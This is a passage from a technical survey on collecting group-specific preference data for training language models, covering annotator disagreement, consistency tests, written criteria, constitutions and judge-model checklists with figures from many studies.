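| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

For group-specific pairs, having several people judge the same answers may matter more than the size of the dataset. In PRISM, only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so two groups' ratings could differ because their members asked different questions. In Community Alignment, a developer can compare how different people judged the same four answers. But if ten people judge them, five from each of two groups, one person changing their mind moves the share of their group that prefers an answer by 20 percentage points, so the developer has to combine results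 from many prompts.

The shared prompts also avoid some of the subjects on which groups are most likely to differ. Zhang and colleagues had Llama draft the prompts and told it to leave out politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the dataset then has no comparable judgements of the same answers from other people.

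Recruitment also fell short of its targets. In India, 69% of annotators were men. Annotators in all five countries had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to write their explanations in it. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

### Caricatures and uneven quality

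An answer written to express a value may be worded in a way that nobody who holds the value would choose. For the survey prompt "Help me talk to my mom", the traditional answer says that she "deserves your obedience and gratitude" and advises against being confrontational. Someone who believes in respecting parents might find this preachy and pick the balanced answer. The survey would then record a less traditional preference, although the person rejected only this way of expressing the value.

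Differences in quality have a similar effect. Suppose traditional content is worth 1 point to a group, but the traditional answer is vague enough to lose 1.5 points. The group will choose the secular answer about 62% of the time. A model trained on those choices would learn that the group prefers secular answers, even though its members were avoiding a vague answer.

The size of the quality gap also affects what DPO learns. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew up to 200 answers per prompt from a single model and scored them with a reward model. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, as developers commonly do, did not steadily improve results as the number of answers grew, and often made them worse. With 200 answers, they usually got the best results by choosing an answer about two standard deviations above the mean score and rejecting one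 about two below. For one Llama model, such pairs gave a win rate of 48.2% on a standard instruction-following test, compared with 34.6% when the rejected answer was only one standard deviation below the chosen one.

Xiao and colleagues studied general quality, where a wide gap between answers is useful. In pairs meant to capture a group's perspective, a wide gap in general quality would teach the model about quality instead. A developer could score the candidates with an ordinary reward model and keep sets whose answers score about the same, so that the group's choice depends more on the values expressed. But the reward model may give secular or self-expressive answers higher scores, so this check could discard good traditional ones. Members of the group should therefore check a sample of the discarded answers.

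The candidate answers may also leave out values that matter to a group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed better learning only on the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, which they had chosen in advance. An instruction to represent "diverse values" might produce four answers about car-free streets that range from tradition to self-expression but never mention residents who cannot walk far. A developer who knows that one group cares about these residents can include them in the instruction, but may not know what else the answers omit.

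In an earlier, exploratory study by the same team, about 200 people in each country judged a small set of prompts and answers, and anyone who found none of the answers suitable could describe a better one. Participants also wrote their preferred answers to four further prompts. The researchers used these replies to check whether their value dimensions captured what people cared about. A developer could run the same exercise with each group before collecting comparisons, and add the answers that people ask for to the candidate sets.

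## Asking for comparisons, ratings and reasons

Once the developer has candidate answers that groups might disagree about, the developer can ask annotators to choose between them, with or without a stated criterion, or to rate them on a scale. Any of these questions can also ask for a written reason.

### One pair, four questions

Suppose the resident whose father needs the car to get to his clinic compares A, which recommends closing more streets, with B, which recommends keeping access. She answers four versions of the question.

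| Format | Question | Her reply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | Which answer is better? | B | Why she prefers B, and by how much |
| Choice under a criterion | Which answer better explains how people who cannot walk far will reach their homes? | B | Whether she prefers B overall |
| Rating | How good is each answer, from 1 to 5? | A: 2, B: 4 | Why, and what a 2 means to her |
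| Choice with a reason | Which answer is better, and why? | B: "A forgets people like my father" | Whether this reason led to her choice |

The bare choice asks the least of her and converts directly into a preference pair, though it leaves her reason unrecorded.

Asking annotators to choose under a criterion makes clear what they are judging, but each criterion needs a separate question. It can also hide the difference between groups. A cyclist who wants the streets closed may agree that B has more about people who cannot walk far, but still prefer A. If both groups pick B under this criterion, only an overall choice would show that they differ in how much the criterion matters to them.

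Ratings record how good each answer is as well as which one is better. Scores of 4 and 5 produce the same preference pair as scores of 1 and 2, but an annotator who gives a 1 and a 2 probably wants a new answer. Ratings also scale well, since rating four answers takes four judgments, while comparing every pair takes six. However, one person's 4 may be another's 3, and equal ratings produce no preference pair.

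Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two formats by having the same fifteen experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings on five criteria, such as composition. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were built from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. However, their full comparison set required 45,900 judgements, against 3,750 ratings.

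A single comparison is not necessarily quicker than a rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), ratings took about 10 seconds each and comparisons were not significantly faster. But participants found comparisons more natural, because they often had to reread a caption before settling on a number.

Asking for written reasons adds proportionally less time when the judgement itself takes longer. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who compared long answers to difficult questions. Choosing an answer took 419 seconds per pair, or 455 seconds when annotators also marked liked and disliked passages, ticked reasons from a list and briefly explained the choice. The increase was only 9%, probably because reading took up most of the time. On a pair that takes 10 seconds to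 judge, the same 36 extra seconds would more than quadruple the time.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two general-purpose datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the paper treated the difference between an annotator's scores for two answers as that annotator's preference. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The datasets used different prompts and annotators, so the lower figure for HelpSteer2 doesn't show that ratings reduce disagreement.

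The researchers used 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a taxonomy of ten causes of divergence. The table shows the share of diverging pairs affected by each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the percentage columns add up to more than 100%. The last column describes what a written reason could add.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What a reason could show |
|---|---|---|---|
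| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Which reading the annotator had in mind |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Whether they wanted more or less detail |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Which headings or lists they disliked |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Often only that it was a matter of taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | How much knowledge they expected of the reader |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | What harm they feared, if any |
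| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | Whether they thought the task possible |
| One answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Whether they objected to the help or the refusal |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Which tone or advice they preferred |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Whether they noticed the error |

Sorting the pairs took some interpretation. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with Cohen's kappa just under 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

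Different causes of disagreement between annotators need different treatment in group-specific data. For example, HelpSteer2 includes a prompt to act as a PostgreSQL server (database software). One answer describes such a server, and the other imitates its command line. If annotators' reasons show that they understood the request differently, the developer should rewrite the prompt instead of recording a group preference. Length and format are harder to handle. A group may prefer shorter answers, but a developer who wants the group's views on streets shouldn't let length decide the choice. Reasons such as "too long" show which pairs were decided by length.

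Annotators who miss an error can't mention it in their reasons, but other people can catch it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. Annotators explained each label they gave, then judged whether each pairing of a label with an explanation was valid. The 500 items received 1,933 explanations and 7,732 validity judgements, four per explanation. Opposite labels can both be kept if each has a valid explanation, while a label with an invalid explanation counts as an error. Developers could add the same validity check to preference pairs, but members of the annotator's own group should take part, since outsiders may reject a reason that the group considers sound.

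Without such information, reward models treat contested pairs much like settled ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the size of a model's score gap could separate pairs on which people disagreed from those on which they agreed. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes scored 0.458, where guessing would score 0.5. Training on every individual label did not help (0.438). A model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, as well as an average, reached 0.615. So individual labels helped only when the model could represent disagreement.

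### Training on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of raters and the treatment of their disagreements affect a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings. An unfiltered model had written the answers, so many were likely to be objectionable. People who rated the same answer gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

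Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. In the same regression, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

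The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of seven base models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the scoring scale. Training on liberal instead of conservative ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. The groups that saw more emotional awareness in the original answers produced models that scored lower on it. This may be because people who find most answers emotionally aware provide less contrast to learn from. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its scores for emotional awareness may also be closer to those liberal or white raters would give. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Ali and colleagues did not have each group judge the model trained on its own ratings.

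The treatment of disagreement had a much larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this difference could come from having more training data, since each answer had 3.1 raters on average. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests majority voting loses useful information about how strongly people felt. The poor result from keeping only unanimous ratings is harder to interpret, because raters disagreed on 85% of answers, which would have left only about 260 of the 1,761.

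The five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a binary scale (−0.242 against −0.198), and a three-point scale fell in between (−0.225). However, everyone had answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers made the shorter scales by merging categories, leaving out neutral ratings for the binary version. The experiment therefore measures the effect of discarding detail after collection. People asked a yes-or-no question from the start might have answered differently. The comparison also measures only toxicity, so it doesn't show which scale would best preserve a group's perspective.

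### Whether there is a preference to record

Keeping every label is worthwhile only if the labels reflect preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many do not. Standard practice is to pool labels and to assume that people have a preference and that the question captures it. Ghafouri and colleagues question both assumptions, citing survey research since the 1960s that found people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

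They divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view on the matter, and the developer should exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so the developer should ask more carefully and interpret the answer with caution. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty question or a confused annotator, so the developer should fix the question or screen the annotator. The fourth type, genuine preferences, is the only one fully suitable for training and for pluralistic methods.

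One answer can't show which type it is, so the researchers propose asking again under changed conditions. For choices, the consistency of annotator $a$ is

$$K_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,c_1)=r_a(x,c_2)\big]$$

$X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x,c)$ is the annotator's response to item $x$ under condition $c$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two responses match and 0 if they don't. $K_a$ is therefore the share of repeated items that get the same response. For ratings, a match can mean a difference of no more than 15 points on a 100-point scale. Three of the four tests use this formula:

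- The test over time repeats the same item later. Low consistency suggests a non-attitude.
- The test of wording changes the phrasing but keeps the meaning. Low consistency suggests a constructed preference.
- The test of order swaps the positions of the two answers. Low consistency suggests that the annotator is taking shortcuts.
- The test of related items instead measures the correlation between responses to different items about the same value, such as several prompts about obedience to parents. A low correlation suggests that the annotator has no settled position on it.

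Weak preferences make the test over time harder to interpret. Someone who picks A 75% of the time, independently each time, will repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). That is 12.5 percentage points above the rate expected from someone choosing at random, yet Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a 75% preference can be reasonable.

The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, 44 of which involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello"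 scores of 10, 50 and 100.

These are proportions of inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most PRISM ratings lack an underlying preference. PRISM participants also rated several answers side by side, so the same greeting may have scored 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three better ones. In that case, the ratings would express comparisons, and the person's preference could have been stable throughout.

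PluriHarms tests the effect of wording more cleanly because it includes three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings. Responses to the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person scored two equivalent requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and harm ratings. Filtering by consistency could then remove people with permissive views as well as people with no settled view. The researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering produces better reward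 models.

None of these tests detects annotators who understand a criterion differently but apply their own understanding consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The data will then appear to show that they disagree about which answer is better, when they were judging different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or analysing differential item functioning, which checks whether people from different groups with similar overall positions still respond differently to a particular item.

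They treat such a difference as a fault in the question, which is only partly right for group-specific data. If one group means "supportive" by "helpful", a model for that group probably should be supportive, and the developer has learned something useful. But a developer who doesn't know about the difference may wrongly teach the model that the group doesn't value information. An annotator's written reason can show how they understood the word.

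The reasons people give can be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people each choose one answer from each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the answer they had rejected and told them it was their choice. In 91% of these cases, they didn't point out the swap. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The justifications people wrote without pointing out the swap were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write.

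Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, and Wu found some justifications that matched the original choice. The participants also had little at stake in these comparisons. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. The resident with the father and the clinic would probably do better than Wu's participants, but she could still have thought of her explanation after choosing.

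### A collection protocol

A developer can guard against most of these problems with a few additions to ordinary annotation. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. Before collection, ask several members of each group to explain the question in their own words, and revise any term they understand differently by accident. Ask annotators for their overall choice before mentioning any criterion, so that the criterion doesn't influence it. Include an option for having no preference, because people without a view will otherwise invent one.

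2. In a session of 40 pairs, make eight of them repeats from earlier in the session, spaced well apart. Eight repeats are too few to judge one person, since someone choosing at random will match on six or more about 14% of the time. Across 50 members of a group they give 400 repeats, enough to estimate the group's consistency to within a few percentage points.

3. Randomise which answer appears first, and swap the order in half of the repeats. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent when the order stays the same and completely inconsistent when it changes. Written reasons won't expose this habit. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, people shown four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position.

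4. Store every label with an annotator code, the order of the answers and the reason. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked for a justification of 10 to 50 words with each choice, but they kept only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those three disagreed widely. If three residents strongly preferred A and two strongly preferred B, that rule would leave three votes for A and no trace of the others. Annotator codes also expose personal habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four people who labelled the same inference items and found that one used "neutral" most often while another used "contradiction" most often.

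5. Keep both answers visible while the annotator writes the reason. Afterwards, show a second person the two answers and the reason, but not the choice, and ask which answer the reason supports. If they name the rejected one, return the pair to the annotator. This would have caught people in Wu's experiment who justified the wrong answer. If the reader can't tell, as with "it was clearer and more helpful", the choice may still be sound, but the developer shouldn't use that reason to explain it.

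## Building preference pairs from written criteria

A developer who can write down a group's perspective as criteria can have a judge model apply them to thousands of pairs of answers, instead of paying members of the group to read every answer. The members still have to check that the criteria describe their perspective correctly.

### From a perspective to a stored pair

Suppose the developer wants pairs that reflect the second group of residents, who mostly prefer to keep car access. The method has five steps.

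1. Write the perspective as criteria, each narrow enough to settle a comparison. "Cares about disabled residents" leaves a judge guessing. "Explains how people who cannot walk far will reach their homes" is something it can look for in an answer.
2. Generate several answers to each prompt, so that some meet the criterion better than others.
3. Give a judge model the prompt, two answers and one criterion, and ask which answer meets the criterion better.
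4. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order, and drop the pair if the verdict changes.
5. Store the criterion with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

The fifth step is easy to skip because the standard format for preference pairs has no field for a criterion. *Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of skipping it, using UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with separate scores for each answer's helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. In nearly 30% of samples, these scores conflicted with the overall score. The researchers labelled each pair by one of the four qualities, chosen at random, and trained a model on the pairs with DPO without indicating which quality had decided each label.

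The model improved less when more of the labels conflicted with overall quality. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length. On this test, the model won 14.0% of comparisons before DPO. After DPO, it won 21.1% when 10% of the training pairs had such labels, 18.1% at 20%, and 16.4% at 30%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues fixed this by training only on the 30% of pairs where the four qualities agreed most, which raised the lowest figure to 24.7%. This suits a developer who wants one general idea of quality, but it discards the pairs where criteria disagree, which show most clearly how one perspective differs from another. A developer who includes the criterion in the input can keep those pairs, because opposite labels under different criteria don't contradict each other.

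### Why a comparison may need a context

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for stating the criterion. People choosing between two answers agree only about 65% of the time, and the paper argues that this is partly because the question they are asked is incomplete. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, and the better answer about etiquette may depend on where the user lives.

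The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Most comparisons of model answers require non-basic judgements, which further information could reverse. An annotator who lacks that information makes assumptions instead, and training then builds those assumptions into the model.

Pitis and colleagues therefore split the task in two: first settle the context, which may be a criterion, a situation or a description of the user, then judge the answers within it. They show that the total error has a limit with one part for each step:

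$$\left|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\right| \;\le\; \left|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c\right| + \left|\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\right|$$

$\Delta_c$ is the true score gap between two answers in the context $c$ that the person has in mind. $\hat{\Delta}$ is the judge's estimate of a gap, and $\hat{c}$ is the context the judge received. The first term on the right is the judge's error when it receives $c$. The second is how much its estimate changes when it receives $\hat{c}$ instead.

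Suppose a resident's true gap between A (close more streets) and B (keep access) is −2, so she prefers B. Given her criterion about people who cannot walk far, the judge estimates −1.5. Given the wrong criterion, "makes good use of public space", it estimates +1. The total error is then 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from the judge and 2.5 from the criterion, so a more accurate judge would barely help her.

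### Two answers that swap places

This approach works only if judges take the context into account. To test whether they do, Pitis and colleagues built the reasonable preference reversal (RPR) dataset, in which every pair of answers comes with two criteria, one favouring each answer.

One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers vitamins and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The second covers sales and the wider market that the topping brings to pizzerias. The entry becomes two training records:

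| Criterion | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Uses verified nutritional facts and historical data | First answer | Second answer |
| Considers the economic impact on the food industry | Second answer | First answer |

Let $g$ be the score gap between the first answer and the second. A model that ignores the criterion has the same $g$ in both records, so its combined Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g)$$

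A model that ignores the criterion can't get the loss below 1.39, the value at $g = 0$, where it is guessing. Length, tone and general quality can't lower the loss further, because anything that raises the first answer's score reduces the loss on one record and increases it on the other. A model that uses the criterion can score the answers with a gap of +2 in the first record and −2 in the second, which cuts the loss to 0.25. The two answers about car-free streets can form the same kind of entry, with one criterion about safer cycling and another about reaching homes without walking far.

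Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write their dataset, starting with about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, the model wrote two criteria and two good answers, with each answer better under a different criterion. They instructed it to choose criteria that reasonable people might hold and to avoid direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. They then had it review its own proposals, with instructions to reject doubtful ones.

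In a second version, it replaced each criterion with a scenario that only implied the criterion, such as a student preparing for a business competition. After another round of filtering, 10,167 entries remained for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 comparisons from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels based on criteria and 95% of those based on scenarios.

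| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% / 50.0% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after training on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Without context, every judge scored close to chance, as the design intended. The trained model's near-perfect scores partly reflect training on the same kind of material, but its accuracy also rose from 67.9% to 78.7% on a separate dataset where system prompts supplied the context.

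Ordinary datasets with criteria are a much weaker test. On Preference Bench, GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.4% without the criterion and 86.0% with it, because the answer that won under the criterion was usually the better one anyway. But RPR's comparisons are easy, a weakness Pitis and colleagues accepted to avoid ambiguous labels. A judge that passes may therefore still struggle when two answers differ only slightly on a criterion.

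### Where the criteria come from

Developers and other experts wrote the first criteria. In Constitutional AI, a judge model applies a list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic drew its published constitution from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and principles proposed by other organisations. Researchers can also write criteria for one subject, as Golazizian and colleagues did in their rubric for respect in traffic stops.

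A sensible principle may not select the answers experts want. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 185 principles from earlier constitutions, a public consultation and psychology. Llama 3 8B applied each one to 1,800 conversations that already had a preferred answer, usually chosen by people. Positive wording, such as "most reliable", matched people's choices better than negative wording, such as "least unreliable", although the two mean nearly the same thing.

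After training, the pattern reversed, and the models followed negatively worded principles well but struggled with positive ones. A developer therefore has to test criteria against the group's choices before training and test them again on the finished model. Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that many principles overlapped. In a safety test, a constitution with 15 of the original 58 principles performed well and preserved the model's reasoning and mathematical abilities.

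Public consultation lets the people a model will affect propose the criteria. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators reduced these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as reporting crimes.

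The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score multiplies the shares of each group that agree. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 95% in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, so no statement could pass without at least about 72% support in each group. The team merged similar statements and reworded them for the judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

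Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. However, its answers to opinion questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. People had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares their opinions.

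*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula keeps either opinion group from outvoting the other, but it doesn't protect a small minority inside a group. If 10% of each group strongly oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still passes with a score of 0.81. More than half of the public principles encourage good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour, and in C3AI, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that trained models had trouble following principles worded that way. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well their model followed its constitution.

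The consensus rule removes the statements that divide the groups, which are the ones needed for group-specific pairs. A developer could instead use the same votes to select, for each group, the statements that its members support and others reject. Statements that everyone supports would supply pairs for which the preferred response should be the same whether or not a group is named.

A developer who already has a group's choices can try to work backwards to criteria. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many recorded choices as possible. Their algorithm works as follows:

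1. A language model looks at each pair and its recorded choice, and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each cluster.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, naming the answer it favours or marking it as irrelevant.
4. The algorithm drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that get no more choices right than wrong. It ranks the rest by right choices minus wrong ones and keeps the top few.

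The hardest test used AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences, with every label reversed so that the rejected response was marked as preferred. Without any principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles inferred from 65 of the reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance.

Findeis and colleagues also applied the method to two groups in PRISM, each born in a different region. The principles suggested that one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted more detail, and each set of principles best matched the choices of its own group. But the data for the first group consisted of 30 pairs in which its members chose the model Mistral-7b over another, so any trait typical of Mistral's style would fit those choices, whatever the members' actual reasons. The researchers also tested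 the principles on the same pairs they had used to derive them, and they warn that a principle can match people's choices without having caused them.

Inferring a profile from a user's choices also works better with more choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set as five simulated users, each with a written profile, and then infer each profile from some of that user's choices. Without a profile, their trained judge matched 53% of the labels. It matched 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the original profile. Real people are probably less consistent than simulated ones, so they may need to supply more choices.

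*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence, from computer code, that recovered criteria help. A language model compared annotators' choices between programs with a judge model's predictions, and summarised what the judge tended to miss or overvalue. Adding this general guidance to the judge's instructions raised its accuracy on new comparisons from 60.4% to 63.3%, and adding further guidance for each type of task raised it to 64.4%. However, the language model guessed the annotators' reasons and no one asked the annotators themselves, so the higher accuracy doesn't confirm that those reasons were correct.

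### Applying a criterion consistently

Breaking a criterion into yes-or-no questions can make a judge more consistent. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), the text evaluation method CheckEval defines broad criteria, splits them into such questions, adds variations and filters the results. *AutoChecklist* (2026) argues that yes-or-no questions avoid the vagueness of numerical scores and the tendency of judges to favour an answer because of its position.

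A prompt template in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives practical rules for writing a checklist. A "yes" must always mean that the answer meets the requirement, the wording must be precise, and most lists should have between two and eight questions. A checklist for the second group of residents might produce these results:

| Question | A (close more streets) | B (keep access) |
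|---|---|---|
| Does the answer mention people who cannot walk far? | No | Yes |
| Does it say how they will reach their homes? | No | Yes |
| Does it say how they will reach a clinic? | No | No |
| Total | 0 | 2 |

B becomes the chosen answer, and anyone who disagrees can see which question decided it. But the total gives all three questions equal weight, and two answers that both earn a "yes" may differ greatly in how well they address the point. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve evaluation. Even the unhelpful questions often overlapped with ones that people had written, so a question that looks reasonable still needs testing.

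Li and colleagues found a similar problem when judges score each answer separately. On BigCodeReward, a set of human choices between programs, a judge asked to pick the better program matched the human choice 60.4% of the time. Five existing methods that scored each program against generated criteria and then compared the totals matched it 48.1% to 55.0% of the time.

CriterAlign instead shows the judge both programs and asks which one better satisfies each criterion. The judge can pick either program, call a tie, or report that there is too little evidence. A tie may mean the criterion is too broad, so a language model splits it into up to two narrower ones and the judge compares the programs again. For example, if two answers about car-free streets tie on "considers people with limited mobility", the narrower criteria might cover access to homes and access to clinics.

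The system then repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards any verdict that changes. This removes only the affected criterion and keeps the rest of the evidence about that pair. A final judge weighs what remains and makes an overall choice. Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single overall judgement | 60.4% |
| Criteria, each program scored separately | 55.0% |
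| Criteria, programs compared directly | 61.8% |
| + narrower criteria after ties | 62.2% |
| + general guidance from human choices | 63.6% |
| + order-swap filter | 64.6% |
| + guidance for each type of task | 66.3% |

Direct comparison accounts for the largest gain. The 0.4-point gain from refining ties could be chance, since accuracy on 3,785 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Li and colleagues tested only preferences about code and did not separate annotators into groups, so the results support the procedure but do not show that it captures a group's perspective.

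A developer who wants group-specific pairs should also leave out the final judge, because it merges the criteria into a single choice using its own weighting. The developer can instead store each separate verdict as a pair, along with its criterion.

The order-swap filter removes only some of a judge's random mistakes. Suppose a judge is always right on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest, so that 10% of its verdicts are wrong. It will pick the same response in both orders on half of the guessed pairs by luck, and half of those picks will be wrong, so about 5.6% of the remaining pairs will be mislabeled. The filter doesn't remove errors that come from misreading a criterion the same way in both orders.

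### What a group says and how it judges

The main objection to written criteria is that people may not judge by the standards they state, and a judge model's own biases may affect how it interprets those standards. In the error bound from Pitis and colleagues, the judge's biases increase the first term, and a criterion that misstates the group's standard increases the second.

There is good evidence that people's stated standards differ from the ones they apply. Searching for biases, Findeis and colleagues found that the principle of choosing the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of choices in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a large collection of users' votes. Few people would propose that principle in a public consultation. Those who chose longer answers may have wanted the extra information, or simply been impressed by the length.

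A list of criteria also leaves out how people balance one against another. Residents who want to keep car access may also want clean air, and a list of both wishes doesn't show which matters more to them when a proposal satisfies only one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model and say resolving them will take much more human input.

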